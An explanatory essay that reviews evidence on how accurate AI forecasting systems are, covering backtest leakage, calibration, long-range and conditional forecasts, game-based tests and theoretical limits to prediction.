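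There is probably no busy prediction market on the metro line. If there were, the woman interested in the flat could probably do about as well by reading the price herself. Without one, scores on market questions are a poor guide to her assistant's accuracy, because the systems that earned them had a market price to start from.

### Leakage in backtests

Many claims about AI forecasting come from *backtests*, in which researchers ask a system to predict outcomes that are already known. A backtest can cover thousands of questions in a day, but it is valid only if the system has no information about the outcomes. *Leakage* is any route by which such information reaches the system.

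Suppose that in 2034 a developer tests an assistant on whether a metro line opened before July 2033. The model can remember the answer if its training text includes an article about the opening. Developers try to prevent this by using only questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, but companies don't always publish an exact cutoff. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't work either, according to earlier research cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026).

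Later information can also reach the AI through search. The developer can tell the search engine to return only pages from before the question date, but a page from 2032 may have a paragraph updated since then or a sidebar with this week's headlines. Search engines can get a page's date wrong too.

The choice of questions can give away the answer even if neither the model's training data nor its search results do. For example, a developer might collect questions that people asked in 2030 and that had resolved by 2034. If one of them is whether the metro line will open before 2040, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be settled until 2040. A model that learns this pattern will score well without knowing anything about metro lines. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) discusses these and other problems, and warns against accepting claims of human-level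 forecasting too readily.

A little leakage can change a close result. In a backtest on ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.111 (lower is better). Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results they checked. A system only as good as the superforecasters would also score 0.108 if it knew the answers to 3% of the questions and gave them with certainty. Leakage could therefore explain the AIA Forecaster's lead, though this doesn't show that it did.

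A live test avoids the problem because nobody knows the outcomes yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation, cites this as a strength of ForecastBench. But live tests are slow and usually smaller. Metaculus published its summer 2026 results on 1 December, and by then developers could be using newer models.

### How good is an ordinary assistant?

Most of the top systems in these rankings are specialised, with their own search tools and several models working together. An ordinary chat assistant may do much worse, especially if it answers from memory. Li and colleagues tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without access to news or search. On the roughly 1,500 most recent questions, giving the base rate every time, whatever the question, scored 0.216 (lower is better). Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while the smaller of two Qwen models did worse than the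 base rate, at 0.234.

This was a backtest with imperfect protection against leakage. Li and colleagues counted questions as new if they resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, but they list later knowledge cutoffs for three of the four Claude models. Leakage would normally have made the models look better, so it can't explain why they beat the base rate by so little. Newer Claude models weren't more accurate in this test, and Opus 4.6 did slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions.

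AI models forecast better when they can search and have more time to reason. Metaculus enters its own bots in FutureEval, each a general-purpose model with a news search and a standard set of instructions. In spring 2026 the best of them, running GPT-5.1, finished 18th of 173. Metaculus also ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. Someone who accepts an assistant's quick default answer may therefore get a worse forecast than the same model could have given.

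In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, one of these standard bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd against 1,130 human entrants. But many people in the Cup answer only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bot also ranked 33rd, which put it below the middle of that group.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems, but gives no data for this. FutureEval's results do show a large gap between good and average systems. In summer 2026, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the team of the best ten scored −0.26. Some AI systems therefore now match expert forecasters, but most of those entered do not.

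### Are the probabilities calibrated?

A high rank doesn't guarantee good calibration. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score can be split up as follows:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

The uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. For the 200 metro lines, of which 60 open on time, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The assistant that always says 30% scores 0.21, all of it from uncertainty. The calibrated assistant that tells the lines apart scores 0.09, because its discrimination of 0.12 is subtracted from the uncertainty.

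Suppose a third assistant sorts the lines in the same way but says 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 10%. Its calibration error is 0.01 and its score is 0.10, so it would rank just below the honest assistant and far above the perfectly calibrated one that always says 30%. Yet one in ten of the lines it calls certain to open on time will not, which would matter a great deal to somebody who bought a flat because of that forecast.

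There is less direct evidence on calibration than on rank, and it is mixed. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Nel in which frontier models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Lu's models were also overconfident about likely events, whereas the AIA Forecaster's average forecasts were too cautious. These findings are compatible, because an average can be too cautious even if some of the individual forecasts in it are overconfident.

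Metaculus adjusted its bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 to correct their calibration. This improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The gain on yes-or-no questions is larger than the 0.009 that the AIA Forecaster got from adding search on ForecastBench questions, so the bots' stated probabilities must have been noticeably miscalibrated.

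Bots sometimes give forecasts near 0% or 100% because they have misread a question or concluded from an old article that it has already resolved. FutureEval's scoring penalizes such mistakes heavily. A bot gains 4 points by giving 99% instead of 95% to something that happens, but loses 161 by giving it 1% instead of 5%. Some developers therefore limit how high or low their bots' forecasts can go. Among the prize-winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest, those who did so tended to score better. This is only a correlation, but it fits the view of Telling the Future's forecaster that AI agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

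Live tests are still too small to check calibration closely. If a perfectly calibrated system gave about a 70% chance to ten of the 99 questions in a FutureEval match, seven of those events would happen on average, but luck would often make it five or nine. A system whose 70% forecasts came true 60% or 80% of the time in the long run could easily get the same results. Checking each level of probability takes hundreds of resolved forecasts from one system, and developers often change their systems before they have that many.

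## Does that accuracy extend to long-range, conditional and unusual questions?

That accuracy probably doesn't fully extend to such questions, and for several kinds nobody has measured it well. The live tests in which AI systems match expert forecasters consist mostly of questions that resolve within months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest time spans. People also want to know what the world will be like in 2050, what a new law would change, whether a disaster is coming and how their own lives will turn out.

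### Forecasts over decades

Forecasters can soon check a prediction of next month's inflation and learn from the error, but they have to wait decades to check a prediction of Europe's borders in 2050, which is too late to learn much. A model that trains on outcomes has the same problem, because it gets no reward until the questions resolve. Even the best human forecasters have mostly proved themselves on short-range questions. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters in its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity as having a record of accuracy over short time horizons.

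Small errors in a yearly probability also grow over time. If a country has a 1% chance each year of acquiring nuclear weapons, its chance over 25 years is 22%. If the yearly chance is 2%, the 25-year chance is 40%. Nobody can tell 1% from 2% by watching one country for a few years, yet the long-range forecasts differ by 18 percentage points.

Astral Codex Ten calls a 2023 study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot" in this area. In it, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. People can therefore forecast decades ahead with some skill, at least on things that change slowly. Tetlock and colleagues chose such topics to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. The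 forecasters were people, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal test of an AI would use a model that knows nothing of modern events. Researchers could train it only on text from before 1930, ask it about 1955 and check the answers immediately. A group at the University of Zurich has trained small models of this kind, named Ranke-4B, with cutoffs as early as 1913. But much less text is available from before 1930 than today's largest models learn from, so a model trained on it would be weaker than the assistants people want to know about. Scanned books might also have modern prefaces that reveal later events. And the answers to a hundred questions about 1955 would all depend on one event, the Second World War.

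Testing forecasts on a computer game avoids both the wait for outcomes and the leakage of answers. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations found cities, trade and fight. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts events up to 210 turns later, and then the computer plays on. The average Brier score of nine models, where lower is better, was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. The last two are worse than the 0.25 that a model would score by always answering 50%.

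Lee and colleagues also compared 30 models' scores in the game with their scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.17 for 150 turns and 0.48 for 210 turns. A model's score on short-range real-world questions was therefore a poorer guide to the accuracy of its longer forecasts in the game. But turns don't convert into years, so these results don't show how fast accuracy falls between 2033 and 2050.

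### Conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Forecasting companies already offer these. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts interviewed in 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. This report is second-hand and gives no figures, and the institute was still working on a better measurement.

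Conditional forecasts are hard to score because most of the conditions never come true. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how that risk would change if language models reached certain capabilities or if various safeguards were in place. Only one combination of capabilities and safeguards will exist in 2028, so nobody can ever score the forecasts for the others.

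Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what an action would change. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a person in 2025 who asks whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. If the economy is bad in 2026 under a Republican president, that would help the Democrats win, and the economy might stay bad whoever won.

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad in 2026. The Democrats win 75% of the time if it is bad and 25% if it is good. A bad economy has an 80% chance of still being bad in 2027, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad, regardless of who wins. Then:

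P(bad in 2027, given that the Democrats win) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

P(bad in 2027, given that the Republicans win) = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35

In this example, a bad economy is 30 percentage points more likely after a Democratic win, although the winner has no effect on the economy. A *causal forecast* estimates what an action would change compared with not taking it. The causal forecast here would be zero, because if somebody could choose the winner, the chance of a bad economy would be 50% either way.

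The same distinction matters for the metro line, which has a 90% chance of opening on time if the council approves the money and a 10% chance if it refuses. Those are the right figures for the woman who is waiting for the vote before she buys the flat, but a campaigner can't use them to work out how much approval would help. The council may be more likely to approve the money if the tunnelling has gone well, and that progress would improve the line's chance of opening on time whatever the council decided.

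Astral Codex Ten describes turning conditional forecasts into causal ones by holding other factors constant. The forecaster compares a Democratic win with a Republican win assuming the economy was already bad, then assuming it was good, and does the same for other factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to work through but manageable for an AI.

This works only if the AI controls for the right factors. If it leaves out something that affects both the election and the economy, the comparison is still biased. If it holds constant something that the election changes, such as business confidence a month later, it hides part of the election's effect. At least one company tries a version of this method, but Astral Codex Ten knew of no study of how well it works.

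### Rerunning history

Nobody can see how 2027 turns out under both results of an election, but researchers can load a saved game of Freeciv, a strategy game, change one thing and see what happens. Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic, or added 500 gold to its treasury. Each of nine models forecast the altered game better, on average, when told about the change.

Another check, with Claude Opus 4.5, was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one, but 0.360 when the condition was the switch to a republic. The model evidently responded to the condition's content, but its last score was worse than it would have got by answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues present these experiments as demonstrations of the method, with too little data for firm conclusions.

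In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with eleven models and a modified version of the game. They changed things such as a civilisation's treasury, cities or attitude to its neighbours, and compared each altered game with an unaltered one from the same starting point. They then checked whether the models had predicted the direction and size of the effect.

For size, the score is

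1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the actual effects).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. If a change adds 100 gold and the model predicts 250, its error is 150 and its score is −0.5, which is worse than predicting no effect. The table gives results for four models, and for GPT-5.6 Sol with extra tools and a manual on how the game works.

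| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasts (0 = extending the trend) | Direction of effect (0 = chance) | Size of effect (0 = predicting no effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but all eleven scored below zero on size. Randomness in the game can't explain the negative scores, because a model that predicted no effect would have scored 0 however noisy the results were. The models changed their forecasts too much, and they changed them about as much for the trivial edits that Li, Yu and colleagues included as placebos as for real edits. The manual and tools made a large difference, so part of the problem was that the models lacked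 information about how the game works.

The models that were best at ordinary forecasts didn't give the best advice either. Plans that an AI player revised with advice from GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 did better than plans it reviewed alone, by 1.40 and 1.28 points respectively. Kimi K3 made the best ordinary forecasts of the four models tested as advisers, but plans revised with its advice did 0.66 points worse. In one game, the player had treated a conditional probability of losing as a certainty. Opus 5 corrected the mistake and told the player to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities.

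Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents, so the size of these errors may not carry over to real policies. But real policies are probably harder to forecast, because no manual explains how they work.

### When growth stops

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models forecast worse on questions about quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing or fall, such as infections in an epidemic.

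The models forecast each quantity with five values instead of one probability. The highest is the *90th percentile*, meaning the model gives the outcome a 10% chance of exceeding it. Merrill and colleagues scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, a version of the Brier score for quantities. They then checked whether models that rank higher on a general index of AI capability also had better scores. A correlation of +1 between the two rankings would mean the more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

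| Test | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Freeciv, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth, then a crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices after 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Twelve episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
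| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

In the two simulated series, more capable models did better when the growth before the crash was steady, so a crash alone doesn't cause the problem. The measles result is the most convincing real-world result because Merrill and colleagues used every suitable season from 1928 to 1962 (1,339 series), whereas they chose the other three datasets knowing that growth had stopped. But the long-range results for measles and Freeciv are uncertain, with 95% intervals that end only just below zero.

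The problem was mostly in the 90th-percentile forecasts. Suppose one model puts the 90th percentile at 1,000 measles cases a week and another puts it at 10,000. The penalty for this forecast is 10% of its distance from the outcome if the outcome is lower, and 90% if the outcome is higher. If there are 200 cases, the first model's penalty is 80 and the second's is 980. If there are 9,000, the penalties are 7,200 and 100. The more capable models behaved more like the second one. They detected the accelerating growth and projected it further, so they received large penalties whenever it stopped.

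A yes-or-no question can miss this entirely. Asked whether there will be more than 100 cases, the two models may give nearly the same answer. On Freeciv's yes-or-no questions, more capable models did forecast better, with a correlation of +0.45. Most claims about AI forecasting rest on tests of this type, so ranking well on them is no evidence that an assistant can forecast how bad an epidemic might get.

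The models in the real-world tests saw only unlabelled numbers, whereas an ordinary assistant would usually have information about what it was forecasting. Such information helped in some cases. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date for COVID-19, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models identified the crisis correctly in 46 of 48 checks. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

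The paper's subtitle claims that more capable models do worse "when it matters most", but the declines in these tests weren't rare. In 91% of the Freeciv worlds, the treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak. With measles, the more capable models' high estimates fitted the severe seasons better but were wrong about the more common, milder ones. A hospital planner might well prefer overestimates to underestimates. The study is good evidence that models extend growth too far, but weak evidence about disasters that almost never happen. Newer models have also overtaken Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested.

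### Progress in AI itself

Forecasts of AI progress have a particularly bad record. According to Astral Codex Ten, the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, according to The Next Web, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems. The forecast was on the wrong side of 50% only if mathematicians accept the proof and it covers the problem as officially stated.

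A single 5% event would be weak evidence of bad forecasting, because such events should happen one time in 20. A series of them would be much stronger evidence if they were independent, since five or more out of 20 such events would happen less than 1% of the time. But forecasts about AI all depend on how fast the technology improves, so forecasters who misjudge that speed will get many questions wrong together. Some experts therefore see the record as one large miss and don't expect it to continue.

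Others think AI may be an exception to the usual method of forecasting. Good forecasters normally start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which works better than reasoning from a big idea. But in AI, the big idea that models improve predictably with more computing power has worked well. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) cites *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical forecasts held up, including its prediction that chatbots would develop into agents and its rough estimate of the computation used in the largest training run of 2024. Most of its political and cultural forecasts were wrong. This is only one scenario, though, and people remember it partly because it did well.

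Extending a trend can also give too low a forecast, as the straight line through past ForecastBench scores apparently did for parity with superforecasters.

Forecasters have underestimated progress year after year, with time to adjust in between. This makes a fault in their method more likely, because after one large miss they should be able to correct their forecasts, and their later errors should go in both directions. Instructions may not easily fix such a fault. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that they had considered asking an AI to assume a fast timeline, but expected it to just raise its estimates for every question about AI without working out the implications.

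### The odds of an AI catastrophe

The *Automatic AI Risks Outlook* is a new project in which AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause disasters of various sizes. Financial Times columnist Tim Harford reported its figures in September 2026. The systems gave less than a 0.5% chance that AI would kill about a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

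These forecasts have several of the difficulties above. They cover decades and an event that has never happened, and they depend on AI progress, which forecasters have tended to underestimate. Faster progress would probably make the dangers arrive sooner, so the figure for 2030 may be too low. But it could also lead to better protection, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities, unlike most quantitative forecasts, don't come from a validated method. AI forecasting systems have a record of accuracy, which gives the Outlook's figures more support than a guess, but that record covers other kinds of question. Waiting will hardly help to check the figures. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%.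 If none happens, their confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to 51%.

The Outlook's forecasts of smaller disasters, starting at losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, are easier to check. Harford notes that people can observe such losses and may learn something from them about the larger risks. If thousand-death disasters happened much more often than the systems predicted, readers would have reason to distrust the low figures for larger ones. Accurate forecasts of smaller disasters would give less reason to trust those figures, because a system could be right about industrial accidents and wrong about an AI that deliberately attacks people.

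### One person's life

A user might also ask her assistant whether she will lose her job in the next six years. In the best-known test of such forecasts, the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families. According to Eurasia Review's *When AI Predicts Your Future, It Can Help Make That Future Happen*, even the strongest models made relatively weak predictions, despite detailed data collected over many years.

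Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information on each of more than 4,000 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job. For grades and material hardship, the best models' squared error was only about 20% lower than if they had predicted the average for everyone. For the other four outcomes, it was about 5% lower. Simple models that used only four pieces of information did almost as well.

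Better algorithms might not have helped much. In a 2024 study, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their lives had been so hard to predict. Some of the causes were events that happened after the researchers had collected their data, and others were circumstances the survey hadn't asked about. With data on only a few thousand families, a model also can't learn how every unusual combination of circumstances tends to turn out.

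An assistant that has read someone's messages for years would know many things the survey left out, such as a quarrel with her manager or a plan to move. It might therefore predict a job loss better than the teams did, but we can't tell from the Challenge how much better. The messages also won't mention a takeover her employer hasn't yet considered.

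## How much better could an assistant of the 2030s be?

An assistant of the 2030s will probably forecast more accurately than the best systems of 2026, but nobody knows by how much. Improvement in AI forecasts must slow before about 2032, because at the recent rate they would be perfect by then, and no system can remove all uncertainty about the future. Researchers disagree about how much of today's error a better system could remove.

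### Extending the trend

In January 2026, the superforecasters led the best AI systems on ForecastBench by 0.017 on the Brier score. The best AI score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, so Bastani and colleagues estimated that the gap equaled about a year of progress. In February, Metaculus (2026) published projections for the general-purpose models it enters itself.

| Milestone | Projected date | What happened |
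|---|---|---|
| AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions | June 2026 | Matched in May |
| The same on market questions | August 2026 | One system ranked higher in July |
| The same on all questions | November 2026 | Parity likely by July |
| Models pass the Metaculus community | April 2026 | Close but still behind in May |
| Models pass Metaculus's professionals | Mid-2027 | Not yet due |

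ForecastBench's dates were slightly too late, partly because "parity" in July was a looser test. It required only that the remaining gap be too small to measure, while the straight-line projection gave the date when the scores would be equal.

Metaculus's date of June 2027 for passing the professionals applies to single models without specialised software. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* (2026) reports that these models trailed the professionals by about 16 points on Metaculus's scale and were gaining about 0.9 points a month. In autumn 2025 the five best specialised bots beat their underlying models by 5 to 11 points, or about six to twelve months of progress at that rate. Subtracting nine months, the middle of that range, from June 2027 gives September 2026 for specialised bots, and a team of ten did nearly match the professionals in summer 2026.

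A few seasons can also give a misleading trend. A straight line fitted to the bot team's first four results against the professionals, through mid-2025, shows the bots falling a further 3.5 points behind each season, but they nearly drew level in the next match. Metaculus (2026) thinks the bots' true level might have been about −15 in all four seasons, with luck producing the apparent decline.

AI forecasting scores can't keep improving at their current rate far into the 2030s, because they would have to become perfect. A perfect score means giving 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything that doesn't, including votes by people who haven't made up their minds. The trend line for AI error on ForecastBench falls by about 0.016 a year. Superforecasters score about 0.085, so a system that matched them in mid-2026 and stayed on the line would reach zero in late 2031. Astral Codex Ten's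 *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* roughly places the best AI systems at 30 on Metaculus's scale and a perfect forecaster at 100. At 0.9 points a month, AI would reach 100 in early 2033.

### The dispute over a ceiling

Dan Schwarz, a co-founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, expects people in 2030 to regard today's decision-making as "complete Stone Age thinking", according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. They think that most of the remaining error can't be removed, because it comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already near the limit of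 accuracy.

Daniel Reeves supports this view with a study he co-wrote. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared betting markets with very simple models, mainly on American sport. In professional football the home team wins 58% of games. Their model added half the difference between the two teams' recent winning percentages. If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors 8, the model gave the home team 58 + 12.5 = 70.5%. They tested several methods on the final difference in points:

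| Method | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 14.5 |
| Home advantage and recent results | 13.7 |
| Average forecast from an online contest | 13.4 |
| Betting markets | 13.3 |

Gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008, yet the market was only 3% more accurate than a model a fan could work out by hand. Goel and colleagues suggested that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

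Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten reads the same numbers differently. Knowing the two teams' records reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the market's extra information reduced it by another 0.4, half as much. Sport is also an unusually hard test, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep the teams evenly matched. The betting markets beat a forecaster who always says 50% by only 0.04 on the Brier score, while the professionals beat that forecaster by 0.13 on Metaculus's questions, which are mostly about geopolitics.

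Scores based on squared errors also make useful improvements look small. Suppose a market gives every home team a 60% chance of winning when the true chance is always 70%. Correcting the mistake would lower the expected Brier score only from 0.22 to 0.21. Goel and colleagues used the square root of that score, which would fall by about 2%. Yet anyone who noticed the mistake could buy contracts worth 70 cents on average for 60 cents.

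Even for films, which nobody designs to be unpredictable, the market was only 6% better than a simple model. Alexander replies that the model already had the number of cinema screens and the volume of Google searches for each film, which are enough to tell a blockbuster from a small independent film. This is a fair defence of the market, but it also supports Reeves, because if two easily found facts provide most of the accuracy, a more intelligent forecaster may have little left to add.

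Alexander puts the chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people at about 70%. He guesses how much better by analogy, on a scale where professionals score about 35 and the best human team scores 40 to 50. If AI improves on people by as much as betting markets improved on simple models, it will reach 56. If it improves on them by as much as Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, improved on ordinary professionals, it will reach 65. At 0.9 points a month, AI would reach 56 around the end of 2028 and 65 around the autumn of 2029. But earlier improvements don't show where the limit is, so the analogies are weak evidence that AI can improve that much.

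### What would settle it

Alexander expects a fairly clear answer within a year and a decisive one within two. If AI systems match the best human teams and then stop improving, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right. A large and lasting AI lead on new geopolitical questions would refute them, if the people could work together and use simple software. If that software included a strong chatbot, the test would no longer compare people with AI. In one trial with 991 participants, help from GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

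Narayanan and Kapoor don't define a "meaningful" lead, and a small one would take a long time to measure. Metaculus's spring 2026 match had 99 questions and a margin of error of about 3.6 points. A match that size can detect a ten-point lead, which the bots would have if they gave 77% to outcomes the professionals gave 70%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,300 questions.

Even a long plateau wouldn't prove that the remaining error can't be reduced. AI systems might stop improving because they all read the same news or because developers run out of good training questions. A more informative test is whether anything still improves their forecasts. If a forecast already makes full use of the available evidence, averaging it with another can't make it more accurate. In spring 2026 the top bot scored −4.51 against the professionals on its own, while teams of two to ten bots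 scored around −2. The difference is uncertain, but it suggests that the best bot was still some way from the limit. Telling the Future's forecaster also points to faults that developers can fix, such as the systems' inability to read some web pages.

Nobody can directly measure the limit on forecast accuracy in the real world, because that would require knowing the true probability of each event. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that people only ever see one outcome. Astral Codex Ten points out that replayable games such as Freeciv are an exception. If a city falls in 70 of 100 replays from the same position, the best possible forecast is about 70%, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. A system that scores 0.25 on such questions could improve by 0.04 at most.

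If there is a ceiling, Alexander would take it as a hint that AI may also stop near human level at other skills, such as persuasion and research. Reeves argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that this gives Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit. He has a good case, because randomness in elections would limit election forecasts but not an AI's ability to prove theorems.

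### Chaos and the weather

Some limits apply to any predictor, however intelligent. In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more accurately extends the useful range of a forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Adding another 20 days would take measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones.

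Scientists have measured this most thoroughly for the weather. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used two very detailed global models to study the middle latitudes, where forecasts of day-to-day weather are useful for about ten days. They estimated that starting data ten times as accurate would add up to five days. A tenfold improvement is a little over three doublings, so this implies errors double roughly every day and a half. A thousandfold improvement would probably add less than three times as much, because errors the size of a thundercloud grow much faster than errors the size of a storm system.

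In 2032, therefore, no assistant will be able to predict whether it will rain on a given day in June 2033. An assistant will still be able to estimate how often it rains in June, because chaos doesn't prevent forecasts of averages. Chaos also matters little when errors grow slowly. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because errors in the planets' positions take millions of years to become large.

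World affairs may leave more room for skill. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen, as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Better forecasting gave them five times the range without better instruments. The study doesn't show whether AI can extend that range by as much again.

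### Hits and flops

People copy one another, so a small early lead can decide what becomes popular. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose on their own. The others belonged to one of eight groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. All eight groups started with no downloads, but different songs became hits in each. One song ranked 26th among the people who chose on their own, first in one of the groups and 40th in another.

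The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. A forecaster who knew exactly how good each song was would therefore have done better than chance, but couldn't have reliably named the hits.

Martin and colleagues looked for a limit to prediction on Twitter in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016). They tried to predict how far posts would spread, using detailed data on the users, the content and the success of earlier posts. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. A better model might have explained more, so they also simulated posts spreading through a similar network. Very accurate prediction was possible in the simulation, but only if the posts were almost equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Even small errors in judging their appeal considerably lowered the best possible accuracy. The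 simulation suggests why better data may bring disappointing gains, but it doesn't show how predictable elections or wars are.

*Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* (2009) lists market crashes, fads and the collapse of regimes among events that involve much of society but that people rarely anticipate. It proposes assessing whether an outcome is predictable before trying to predict it. According to *FuturICT* (2011), a proposal for a large project to model society, useful forecasts of the distant future can be expected only for a few broad trends, such as population growth. It adds that exact timing is generally difficult to forecast.

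Forecasts can also change the events they are about, which creates a separate limit.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a logical argument for another limit in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, because then it would already have been discovered. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. Popper applied the argument to calculating machines as well as scientists, since neither can predict its own future results.

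Scientists developed CRISPR, a method of editing genes, in 2012. Anyone who could have explained in 2000 how to use it would have invented it 12 years early, so forecasts made that year of what gene editing would cost in 2020 had to leave it out, however careful the forecaster was.

Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a future discovery, but not estimating when one will come or how often such discoveries occur. The systems that forecast whether colds would halve by 2040 could use the record of failed vaccines and the usual time it takes to develop a medicine, without knowing how to halve colds. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as forecasts of AI progress have been, but Popper's argument doesn't show that they must be.

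An AI that can do research might make some discoveries sooner, and its later forecasts could take them into account. It still couldn't base a forecast on discoveries that hadn't been made yet.

### What a better system could remove

Alexander suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may involve almost no irreducible uncertainty, the opposite of a football game. He thinks someone who fully understood AI and economics could know almost everything relevant to the answer. This seems too strong, because the answer also depends on laws that nobody has drafted and perhaps on discoveries that nobody has made. But he is right that experts disagree partly because they don't understand the present well enough, and a better forecaster could understand more of it.

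Some faults of current systems can clearly be fixed. When AI models predicted how much a change would alter a game of Freeciv, they did worse than if they had always predicted no effect. A system that does worse than such a simple rule isn't near the limit of what anyone could predict.

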